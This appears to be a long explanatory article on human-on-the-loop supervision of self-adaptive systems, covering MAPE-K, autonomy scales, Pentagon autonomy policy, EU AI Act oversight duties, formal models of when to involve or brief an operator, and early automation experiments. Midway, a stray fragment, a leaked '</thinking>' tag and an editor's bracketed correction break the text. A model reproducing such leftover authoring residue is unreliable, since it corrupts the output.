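# Human-on-the-loop supervision of self-adaptive systems and the use of generative AI to support it

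## What it means for a human to be on the loop

A self-adaptive system changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs so that it keeps meeting its goals as conditions change. For example, a web service might rent extra servers when traffic climbs, or a network of battery-powered sensors might turn down its radios to save energy. Engineers build such systems because they cannot foresee every fault, load or change in the weather, and because adjusting everything by hand would be slow and expensive. Often a person still watches the system. Researchers call this person a human on the loop if they let the system act by itself and step in only when something looks wrong.

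The operator's job is harder than it sounds. The operator is the person who supervises the running system, as distinct from its designer or end user. They have to work out what the software is doing, spot the occasional bad decision among many good ones, and intervene while it can still help. Researchers have proposed using generative AI to support them. The term covers models that produce text, code, images or plans, and the proposals mostly involve large language models, which could, for instance, explain in plain words why the system made a change. Evidence is needed to establish whether such aids improve what operators understand, how they intervene and how far they trust the system. Interpreting that evidence requires a clear idea of what an operator on the loop needs to be able to do.

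### Inside a self-adaptive system

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) gives two principles from the software engineer Danny Weyns. The external principle is that a self-adaptive system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. The internal principle is that the system has two parts, a managed system that does the work users want done and a managing system that adapts it. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system when the goals are at risk. For example, the managed system might be a sensor network that collects data, which the managing system adjusts to use as little energy as possible.

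The standard model of the managing system is MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM published it in 2003. Suppose six drones are searching a hillside for a missing walker. The drones and their cameras are the managed system. The managing system is a program at the ground station, and its goal is to search as much of the hillside as possible while ensuring that every drone lands with at least 20% battery left.

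1. Monitor: the program collects data on the drones and the weather. Wind rises over the ridge. Drone 4, with 55% of its battery left, now uses 3 points a minute where it used 2 before.
2. Analyse: the program checks whether the goals still hold and, if they don't, evaluates the options. Drone 4 has ten minutes of ridge left to search and then a six-minute flight home. In calm air that would cost 32 points and leave 23. In the wind it costs 48 and leaves 7, well under the limit. Drone 4 could instead search a sheltered valley for eight minutes at the old rate and then fly home through the wind, which leaves 21.
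3. Plan: the program turns the best option into steps. Drone 4 will leave the ridge, drop into the valley and fly a new search pattern there.
4. Execute: the program sends drone 4 its new waypoints.

All four steps draw on the shared knowledge, which here includes a map, a model of battery use, the wind readings and the 20% rule. Real systems do not always keep the steps separate, and Mahdavi Hezavehi notes that one decision-making component may do both the analysing and the planning. She also reviews a system similar to this example, a 2023 design by Purandare and colleagues for small uncrewed aircraft. An algorithm judges how stable the aircraft is and then steadies it, makes it loiter or lands it where it is.

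IBM named its early programme "autonomic computing" after the part of the nervous system that runs the body without conscious attention. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, that designers first meant these systems to run with minimal human intervention, and that the case for bringing people back rests largely on trustworthiness. Mahdavi Hezavehi's review suggests a more specific reason. Most methods for choosing an adaptation weigh only its expected benefit, some also weigh the cost of making the change, and very few estimate the risk. A person may know about a danger or an opportunity that nobody put into the model. For example, the drone operator may have just taken a call from a farmer who saw a light on the ridge, which the battery model does not take into account.

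### What happens if the person does nothing

One question sorts out most arguments over who is in control: what happens if the person does nothing?

Under human-in-the-loop control, the system cannot complete an action until a person decides or acts. Under human-on-the-loop control, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. Under fully autonomous control (also called human-out-of-the-loop), the system also acts by itself, but nobody is in a position to intervene while it operates. An intervention is any act by the operator that changes what the running system does: a veto, a correction, a new goal, a takeover or a stop.

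The rerouting of drone 4 would go like this under each arrangement.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the problem | The program | The program | The program |
| Who decides | The operator | The program, unless the operator vetoes | The program |
| Who acts | The program, once the operator approves | The program, after a 20-second wait | The program, at once |
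| Time to object | No limit on refusing, but 20 seconds to approve | 20 seconds to veto, then a short time to reverse | None |
| If the person does nothing | Drone 4 stays on the ridge and lands with 7% | Drone 4 searches the valley and lands with 20% | Drone 4 searches the valley and lands with 21% |

The 20 seconds come from the battery. The valley plan would land the drone one point above the limit, and on the windy ridge the drone uses one point every 20 seconds. After a longer delay, the plan would land it below the limit. An operator in the loop therefore has limited time to decide, even though the program waits for her. If she is on the phone too long, she can no longer use the valley plan, and a few minutes later even flying straight home would leave drone 4 short of its reserve. Waiting for a human is safe only if the system can safely do nothing in the meantime, but a drone in a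 gale keeps draining its battery while it waits.

On the loop, she has 20 seconds to veto the drone's turn. If she vetoes in time, because of the farmer's light, drone 4 carries on along the ridge and lands with 7% charge, a risk she has chosen to take. If she changes her mind one minute after the drone has turned away, it has to climb back against the wind, and it would finish the ridge and land with 2%. After two minutes, the button on her screen still works, but the drone no longer has enough charge to finish the ridge and get home.

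The last row of the table shows an awkward feature of the test. When nobody intervenes, the flight is almost the same whether the operator is on the loop or absent. The only difference is that an operator on the loop could have objected. If she never looks at the screen, the fleet is in effect fully autonomous. Similarly, an operator in the loop who approves every request within a second adds little.

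### Where the terms come from

The idea of supervising a machine that has some control of its own is older than the phrase "on the loop". Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called it supervisory control and contrasted it with direct teleoperation, in which a person steers a remote machine by hand. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of "loop" language, suggest that Sheridan's drawing may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. In it, sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the actuators, and an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the whole system.

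In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea vehicles, also laid out a ten-step scale of automation. The present distinction falls in the middle of the scale. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, as in drone 4's 20-second wait. At level seven it acts and then always tells the human. At level eight it reports what it did only if the human asks, and at level nine only if its own program calls for a report. Levels eight and nine are harder to place, because a person at the console may have the authority to intervene but not know that there is anything to intervene in. At level ten the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

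A single number was too coarse to describe a whole system. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These correspond fairly closely to monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The drone operator could be in the loop for planning, because she approves each route, but have no part in monitoring, so she sees only the problems the program has found.

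In 1991, Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, wrote about aviation using another pair of terms, management by consent, in which the automation may not act until the pilot agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot steps in. Management by consent corresponds to being in the loop, and management by exception to being on it. Billings's terms are arguably better, since a newcomer can tell from them what the person's silence means.

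The military made the phrase "on the loop" well known, mainly through commentary on Directive 3000.09, a US policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three phrases to three kinds of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop), an operator has selected the target or the specific group of targets. With a human-supervised weapon (on the loop), the operator can watch and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous weapon (out of the loop) selects and engages targets without further intervention. The official definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), instead counts operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, because they too can engage a target without further input. The Pentagon's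 main distinction is therefore between semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, whether or not an operator supervises them.

Having a human on the loop carries legal weight under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage materiel and not people. The exemption probably exists because nobody can approve interceptions one at a time when a salvo is seconds away.

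The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for all three arrangements. It does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of that revision, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials and world leaders still cite this nonexistent requirement.

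The definitions may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Practice seems to be moving from requiring human consent towards human intervention by exception. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from the same month, describes a revised targeting doctrine that foresees a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

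### Loose usage

Researchers use these terms no more strictly than the military does. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes a person as in the loop when they help carry out the managing system's functions, and on the loop when they observe and act only when needed. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't address what the system does when the person says nothing. A volunteer who radios wind readings to the ground station would be in the loop by her definition, even if no drone ever waits for him.

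Li and colleagues use "on the loop" much more broadly, to cover three uses of generative AI: learning users' preferences, making the system transparent and supporting collaboration between people and machines. Transparency fits, since a supervisor has to see what the system is doing. Preference learning fits badly, because Li and colleagues themselves describe the people involved as mainly "stakeholders to be satisfied by the system", and somebody who tells her heating system that she likes warm mornings is not supervising it. A good result for a preference-learning tool is therefore not evidence about supervision, even when both appear under the same heading. Collaboration covers cases in which a person does part of the task, or corrects intermediate results before the system continues, and some of these are closer to being in the loop.

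Other authors use "in the loop" for any human participation. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, which requires only that human input be kept in the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They argue that the metaphor confuses two kinds of loop. In an information loop, a person receives information and isn't expected to respond, as when a friend keeps you in the loop. In a control loop, the person's response changes what the machine does. A dashboard can put an operator in an information loop while leaving her outside the control loop. The sentence "a human remains in the loop" is then true in the information sense but not in the control sense, which is the one that matters.

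Companies can also benefit from being vague about the human's role. Wilson and colleagues argue that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a company has a reason to mention a human without saying what that person does. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the directive's update was pending, weapons contractors will often use whatever terms win the contract. In the article's best example, the label understated the operator's role. Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. The drone could have operated in either mode, because such a label describes how somebody has configured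 a system for a given action, and the configuration can change overnight without any change to the machine.

### Time, attention and the power to reverse

Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to ask, as Wilson and colleagues propose, who is involved, what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect. For an operator on the loop, most of the answers depend on how much time and attention she has and whether she can undo what the system did.

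Drone 4's operator has a 20-second veto window in which to notice the message, read it, remember the farmer's call, decide and press the button. Her command then needs time to work. Mahdavi Hezavehi mentions research by Cámara and colleagues on the delay between triggering an adaptation and seeing its effect, as something a self-adaptive system should take into account when it chooses what to do. The same delay applies to human corrections. An operator who cannot tell whether her last command has taken effect may well send it again, or send the opposite.

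An operator's attention runs out quickly. Suppose each of the six drones proposes a change every two minutes. The operator then receives a proposal every 20 seconds on average, and she has the full 20 seconds for each only if they arrive evenly spaced and she does nothing else. Doubling the fleet halves that time, although every drone still nominally has a human on the loop. A person who has seen 200 sensible proposals in a row is also unlikely to read the next one closely, a tendency psychologists have studied in the laboratory for decades.

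The power to reverse can make up for a shortage of both. If a web service rents ten servers too many, an operator who notices an hour later can release them, and the mistake costs a little money. Nobody needs to watch that system second by second. A weapon that has fired is at the other end, and there the veto window is all the protection that supervision offers. Drone 4 is in between, with a decision that she can reverse for a minute or so at a growing price. I would rather... <br>

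### What an overseer must be able to do

Three terms from psychology describe the operator's state of mind.</thinking> 

[Correction: the fragment "I would rather... <br>" just above the last sub-heading is a slip of mine; please delete it. The section continues here.]

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator might know that drone 4 is slowing, that the wind is the cause, and that the battery will run low before the drone finishes searching the ridge. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, so an operator might be right to trust the program about batteries but doubt it about where a lost walker would go. Over-reliance is accepting the system's output or action when it is wrong.

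European law turns much the same concerns into a list of abilities. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, and providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
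- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

The article leaves open whether the human is in the loop or on it, except for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Wilson and colleagues find the article's legal meaning still unclear.

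The duties do not apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many self-adaptive systems will never count as high-risk, but the list can be used to assess them too. A generated explanation helps with the first and third abilities only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual causes of a decision rather than merely plausible ones. A fluent explanation of a bad decision could make over-reliance worse. Operators' reports that they like a tool are weak evidence of whether they can catch an error with it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for catching an error, so Drone 4's operator could have every ability on the list and still need 25 seconds.

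## Formal models of when a system should involve its operator

In principle, the managing system could predict when an operator such as drone 4's will be too slow, and involve her only when she is likely to help. David Garlan, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-authors began publishing mathematical models of that decision in the mid-2010s. They treat the operator as an unreliable component, with a delay and a probability of success, and calculate whether the system's expected performance is better with or without her. In later models, they also consider whether to give her an explanation first or warn her that a task is coming.

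### A sensor network that texts its operator

*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) models DCAS, industrial software that collects readings from large sensor networks at renewable-energy plants. Computers called processor nodes fetch data from devices such as wind towers and solar panels and store it in a database. The nodes should process as many requests per second as possible, but each one costs money to run. When somebody connects new devices and the active nodes are full, the system has to activate another node.

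The program can attach new devices automatically, by activating a spare node already in place and connecting them to it. This is quick, but the program cannot move devices already attached to other nodes, so some capacity goes unused. Alternatively, it can text an operator, who works out which devices belong on which node, restarts the nodes that get new devices and deploys the new node. This takes longer but uses the hardware better. In the model, the automatic method adds 80 requests per second and the manual one adds 150. Either adds a dollar an hour to the running costs. The program allows 10 seconds for the automatic method to take effect and 50 for the manual one. If the new devices are still unattached after 50 seconds, it activates the spare node instead.

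Cámara and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop adaptation, although if the operator ignores the text, the system loses 50 seconds and continues. She isn't supervising either, since her role is to carry out an adaptation and she has nothing to veto. The same paper also mentions people who act as sensors, by reporting anomalies that software cannot easily detect, and people who help to choose the adaptation. A follow-up chapter by Cámara, Garlan and colleagues (2016), *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, again concentrates on people who do tasks that are hard to automate. The model therefore bears on supervision only indirectly. It accounts for a person's time and mistakes, but it leaves out the supervisor's main job, which is to notice a bad decision.

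### The operator as a probability

Cámara and colleagues describe the operator with three functions, which they adapted from work by Eskins and Sanders on how people affect the security of computer systems.

- Opportunity is 1 if she is on site and not busy, and 0 otherwise. At 0 the system cannot choose the manual method.
- Willingness covers passing conditions, in this case stress on a scale from 0 to 10. It equals (10 − stress) / 10.
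- Capability covers fixed attributes, in this case training on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals training / 3 below 0.4, training itself from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 above 0.8.

An available operator's probability of success is her willingness times her capability. An operator with training 0.7 and stress 3 has a willingness of 0.7 and a capability of 0.7, so she succeeds with probability 0.49. "Willingness" is a slightly misleading name, because a stressed operator in this model never refuses the job but fails at it more often.

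### A game against the clock

The next step puts the operator, the software and their surroundings into a stochastic game, in which players take turns and chance settles the outcome of some moves. One player is the system, including the operator, and it tries to score as many points as possible. The other is the environment, which tries to keep the score down. In each round the system scores

0.8 × (requests per second / maximum requests per second) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes / maximum nodes)

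so throughput counts four times as much as saving money. While the operator works on the new node, the score stays where it was. When her time is up, the game branches. With probability 0.49 the node is running and throughput jumps, and with probability 0.51 she has failed and the system turns to the automatic method.

Cámara and colleagues solved the game with probabilistic model checking. The tool they used, PRISM-games, examines all the states the game can reach and calculates the highest expected total the system can guarantee by the end, whatever the environment does. A simulation would only estimate this total from a sample of runs. Each analysis covers one kind of operator, so they repeated it for a grid of training and stress levels.

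The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the environment in this model can only advance the clock. The system therefore has no real opponent, and the result is an ordinary expected value. The authors deliberately kept the environment simple and note that network delays, for example, could be added.

### What the model recommends

Over 200 time units, the automatic method scores 112.75 for every operator, because no person takes part. The manual method, with its automatic fallback, scores above 140 if the operator is fully trained and relaxed, and averages 114.66 over the whole grid. A system that picks the better method for each operator averages 118.17. It picks the manual method in about 45% of cases, but never when the operator's training is below 0.4 or her stress is above 8. The more stressed the operator is, the more training she needs for the system to pick the manual method.

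Cámara and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.93 points, or nearly 8% over either method alone. This figure overstates the benefit because they measure the gap between the better and the worse method in each case. A plant that always uses the automatic method would gain 5.42 points (118.17 − 112.75), or 4.8%. One that always texts the operator would gain 3.51 points, or 3.1%.

The 45% is the share of points on a grid that weights every mix of training and stress equally, including panicking novices, whom no plant would text. It therefore doesn't estimate how often a real system would involve its operator.

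The paper does not draw out a more useful result in its averages. Asking the operator gains about 12 points on average where she is the better choice but loses only about 6 where she is the worse choice, because the automatic method takes over when she fails. A fallback that limits the loss in this way makes it reasonable to ask an operator who might fail.

### A simpler calculation

Counting only throughput and ignoring running costs makes the trade-off easier to see. This simplification uses the paper's values but will not reproduce the game's results exactly.

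Suppose the plant needs the extra capacity for T seconds. The automatic method delivers 80 × (T − 10) extra requests in that time. If the operator succeeds, she delivers 150 × (T − 50). If she fails, the fallback starts after 50 seconds and takes another 10, so the plant gets 80 × (T − 60). Texting her pays if her probability of success, p, is high enough:

p > 4000 / (70T − 2700)

The numerator, 4,000, is the number of requests the plant loses by waiting 50 seconds, at 80 requests a second, for an operator who then fails. The denominator is the difference between the outcomes when she succeeds and when she fails. If the need lasts 120 seconds (T = 120), she is worth texting only if her probability of success is at least about 0.70. For T = 600, the threshold is about 0.10. If the need lasts less than about 96 seconds, even an operator who always succeeds is not worth texting. The operator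 who succeeds with probability 0.49 is worth texting if it lasts longer than about 155 seconds.

The table starts from a need of 200 seconds and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability needed | Her probability | Text her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, 200 seconds | 0.35 | 0.49 | Yes |
| The need lasts 120 seconds | 0.70 | 0.49 | No |
| The need lasts 600 seconds | 0.10 | 0.49 | Yes |
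| The manual job takes 65 seconds, not 50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | No |
| The manual job takes 100 seconds | More than 1 | 0.49 | No |
| The manual job adds 110 requests per second, not 150 | 0.75 | 0.49 | No |
| There is no automatic fallback | 0.68 | 0.49 | No |
| Her stress is 6, not 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | No |

A designer could easily be wrong by this much. Fifty seconds seems optimistic for reading a text, reassigning devices, restarting nodes and deploying a new one. If the job took ten minutes, even a perfect operator would be worth texting only if the need lasted more than 21 minutes. The next section covers measured takeover times, which give some idea of how long people need to get back into a task.

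The full game still picks a fully trained operator with stress 8, who succeeds 20% of the time, although this calculation, which considers only throughput, requires a 35% success rate. Running costs may explain part of the gap, since a node that starts later costs less.

### Where the numbers came from

DCAS is real software, and the researchers had a prototype that could add nodes automatically. The human part of the model has much less empirical support. Cámara and colleagues give no source for the willingness and capability functions, and they left live experiments with people to future work. They write that designers would rely on expert knowledge or field data from similar systems for the delays and benefits of each method. They describe the fixed benefits and costs in the paper as illustrative.

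Some of the recommendations follow from the shape of the functions. An unstressed operator with training 0.39 succeeds 13% of the time, and one with training 0.40 succeeds 40% of the time, which is why the system never picks anyone below 0.4. If capability equalled training, the operator with 0.39 would exceed the 35% threshold in the table. An unstressed operator's success rate also jumps from 80% to 100% as soon as her training passes 0.8.

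The stress function is a straight line, so the calmest operator always does best, which is doubtful for people who mostly watch. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites evidence that performance also gets worse when workload is low, as it often is for someone supervising a system that rarely needs them. The model also multiplies willingness by capability, so stress reduces everyone's chances by the same proportion, although experienced operators may well cope better with it than novices. According to the paper's introduction, stress and training can affect how long a task takes, but the model varies only the probability of success. The delay stays fixed, even though 15 more seconds are enough to change the decision in the table.

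A plant could estimate the probability from its own records, but distinguishing a success rate of 0.49 from the required 0.35 with 95% confidence takes roughly 50 recorded attempts under similar conditions. Few plants will have that many attempts by the same operator at the same level of stress.

The approach is still useful. No plausible operator is worth waiting for when the need lasts less than a minute and a half, but nearly any operator is when it lasts ten minutes. The exact figures for the operator matter only between those durations, so a designer who works out the threshold first knows whether she has to measure them.

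### Whether an explanation is worth the time

Unlike the operator who gets the text message, an operator on the loop has to catch bad adaptations. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) argue that explaining each decision to her helps in some cases but not others. An explanation may help her understand why the system made a decision and adjust her confidence in it, but reading it delays action, and she may still judge wrongly.

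Li, Adepu and colleagues describe an explanation by its content, its effect and its cost. The content is what the explanation tells the operator, the effect is how it changes their understanding and confidence, and the cost includes the delay and the risk of a bad judgement. The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to determine when explaining raises the system's overall utility. Their main result is a decision procedure that can recommend withholding an explanation.

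One inequality captures the basic trade-off, though it is a simplification and not the formula in their framework. Let q be the share of adaptations that are bad. The operator stops a share h₀ of the bad ones without an explanation and h₁ with one. She also wrongly stops a share f₀ of the good ones without an explanation and f₁ with one. Missing a bad adaptation costs L, stopping a good one costs K, and the time spent reading costs D. Explaining pays if

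q × (h₁ − h₀) × L > (1 − q) × (f₁ − f₀) × K + D

In an invented example, 5% of adaptations are bad, and an explanation raises the share of these that the operator stops from 40% to 70%. It also makes her more suspicious, so the share of good adaptations she wrongly stops rises from 2% to 4%. Missing a bad adaptation loses 100 points, a wrongful veto loses 20 and reading the explanation loses 1. The left side, the gain from stopping more bad adaptations, is 1.5 points, and the right side, the loss from extra wrongful vetoes and reading, is 1.38, so the system should explain, though by a small margin. It should not explain if only 4% of adaptations were bad, or if the explanation raised her detection rate only to 60%.

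An explanation that increases over-reliance can make h₁ lower than h₀, in which case it does harm even if it takes no time to read.

The hardest quantity to estimate is probably q. If the system's model leaves out some danger, the system will rate the adaptation as safe, and a rule like this one may withhold the explanation when the operator would have spotted the mistake. For example, Drone 4's turn away from the farmer's light would look routine to the system. A designer could set q from the record of past mistakes instead of the system's confidence in the current plan. That would be safer, but it would give up much of the benefit of choosing case by case.

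The 2020 paper was an early sketch, which Li, Adepu and colleagues presented in a conference track for new ideas. In *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system. A realistic plant makes the delays and the consequences of mistakes more believable, but it cannot establish how much an explanation improves an operator's judgement.

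Other researchers build the decision into the architecture of the software. *MAB-EX*, short for monitor, analyse, build and explain, is a loop modelled on MAPE-K. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022), the first two phases watch the system and decide whether a user or someone else needs an explanation. The build phase locates the system's current state in a model and traces the events that led there. The last phase presents the result in a form that suits the recipient, so an engineer and a customer can get different accounts of the same event. A cost-benefit rule could make the decision in the second phase.

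How often a system should explain itself also depends on the application. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) notes that certain time-critical systems may need to be able to explain themselves continuously, while occasional explanations are enough for others. This is in slight tension with the inequality, since operators of time-critical systems can least spare the time to read explanations. The two are compatible if the system always has an explanation ready but shows it only when the operator has time for it or asks.

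### Explaining a task before somebody does it

Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply similar reasoning to operators who carry out adaptations themselves. They describe an explanation by how it affects the operator's ability to do this effectively. The planner can then include an explanation as a step in its strategy if the expected improvement is worth the delay. They used PRISM-games, the same tool as in the sensor-network model.

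The example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. A sudden surge could also come from readers looking for news about an earthquake. An operator who knows why the system suspects an attack is less likely to block those readers, but the site may become very slow while she learns the reason. The result is again a method for deciding when to explain.

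The sensor network example shows roughly how large the trade-off is. Suppose the text message includes an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, which delays everything else, including the fallback, by ten seconds. For a need lasting 200 seconds, texting the operator without an explanation yields 16,737 extra requests on average. The explanation is worth adding only if it raises her probability of success from 0.49 to about 0.60. If the need lasts 600 seconds, raising it to 0.52 is enough. At 120 seconds, the automatic method would still be better unless the explanation raised her probability above 0.96. These figures extend the simplified calculation above and count only throughput.

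### Advance notice

Explanations would be less of a burden if the operator could read them before the emergency. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) models a notice that tells the operator a task is coming. The idea comes from cognitive science on attention and context. Someone interrupted without warning first has to understand what the new task is about, and in the model the notice works by improving this understanding, called task context comprehension.

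Whether to send a notice depends on the operator, who may ignore it or lack the training to use it, and on the state of the system and its surroundings. The method determines when to send a notice and what form it should take. Li, Cámara and colleagues illustrate it with people and robots that deliver goods together. For example, a robot that will soon need someone to take a parcel could alert that person while the robot is still on its way.

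The sensor network example can be extended with a few more assumptions. Suppose an engineer has scheduled new devices to come online, so the system can predict that it will soon need another node. It warns the operator, who reads half of such warnings. When she reads one, her chance of success rises from 0.49 to 0.65. Over 200 seconds, the warning yields about 900 extra requests on average. By comparison, the ten-second explanation loses about 1,100 requests from its delay alone.

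However, the system has to predict the task. If the devices never come online, the operator has interrupted other work unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms she may read fewer than half of the warnings. The value of a warning then depends on how accurate the last few were. A model that assumes a fixed probability of her reading each warning would leave out this effect.

### Replacing assumptions with measurements

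All these models need numbers for what goes on in an operator's head. Wang and Pinto, who surveyed models of human operators for aviation, explain why such numbers are hard to get. Engineers can model a machine because they design it, and they can model its environment from knowledge of the field. A model of a person has to account for psychology, neurology and social behaviour, which are difficult to formalise. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of workload, and different ways of measuring it often disagree. Trust and situation awareness are also hard to define precisely or measure directly. (COMPASS, which a later section describes, is one attempt to model a user's hidden mental state.)

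Wang and Pinto still consider such hidden states useful for engineering and point out that a safety analysis that leaves out human failure is incomplete. That seems right, since even a crude model of the operator is better than implicitly assuming that she never makes mistakes. But a formal proof covers only the situations in the model, so if the assumed operator differs from the real one, the proof is little help in predicting what will happen on her shift.

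*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) reports a study in which Garlan's group measured one of the missing quantities. The 99 participants had to say whether a robot's route was the best option for them. Each had a set of priorities for travel time, collisions and intruding on private rooms, but could not see the robot's own priorities. The control group of 50 read a description of the route and its expected consequences. The other 49 also read about an alternative route and why the robot had rejected it, for instance because saving a minute was not worth a higher risk of collision.

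Participants who got this explanation were 3.8 times as likely to judge the plan correctly (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). They were also more confident, by 0.42 on a five-point scale. Without it, participants tended to agree with the robot, which is a problem when the robot's priorities differ from the user's. The explanations filled a fixed template with figures from the planner's model, so they reported the actual trade-off behind the decision. Free-form text from a language model is not guaranteed to do this.

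The study shows that an explanation can improve judgement, but the result is hard to apply to an operator on the loop. Half of the scenarios contained a plan that was wrong for the participant, whereas a supervisor may see one bad adaptation in a hundred. The participants judged routes on a map and had no running system to supervise, and the reported results do not account for the time they spent reading.

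Even if the result did carry over, it might not settle whether the system should explain. The 3.8 comes from a logistic regression, so it is presumably an odds ratio. It would then raise the invented operator's rate of stopping bad adaptations from 40% to about 72%, with a confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. With the other numbers unchanged, explaining is worthwhile only if she stops at least about 68% of bad adaptations, so the system should explain at the central estimate but not at the lower end of the interval.

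## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation

The formal models rely on assumptions about how quickly and how well an operator responds. Psychologists have measured both for decades, mostly with students and drivers in simulators. Hardly any of the experiments used a self-adaptive system in the strict sense, and none of those described below used generative AI. But the participants had much the same job as an operator, which was to let the automation work, notice when it went wrong and take over.

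### The jobs that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst prepared for. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. In an industrial plant, the operator's remaining tasks are usually to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

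Taking over is hard for someone who rarely does it. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while unpractised ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. A formerly skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice, and she will probably have to take over when something is already wrong. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, far longer than the 20 seconds available to the operator of drone 4.

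Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 to support the claim that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a drone with a failing motor might fly straight until its other motors can no longer make up the difference.

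A person also cannot verify decisions in real time when a computer makes them faster and from more information than she can, so she can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based this argument on practical experience and relatively few earlier studies. Later researchers tested parts of it separately, and some parts have held up better than others.

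### Losing track of the system

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been watching automation are often worse at taking over than people who were already doing the task. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task, in which students made decisions with help from an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts). The experiment compared five levels of automation, from none to full. At one intermediate level the program needed the participant's consent to act, and at another it acted unless the participant vetoed its decision.

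The researchers then made the expert system fail. They measured how long participants took to make decisions without it and tested their situation awareness. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on the level of control. Participants using automation could still report the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

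If they were right, adding more readings to a dashboard would do little to help an operator on the loop. She would need help understanding what the readings imply, so explanations are reasonable to try.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. People recovered less well from a computer failure when the computer had been carrying out the task. But their awareness tended to be better at higher levels of automation, the opposite of the 1995 result. Awareness therefore doesn't fall steadily as automation increases, and it seems to matter which part of the job the computer takes over.

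### Missing failures while busy

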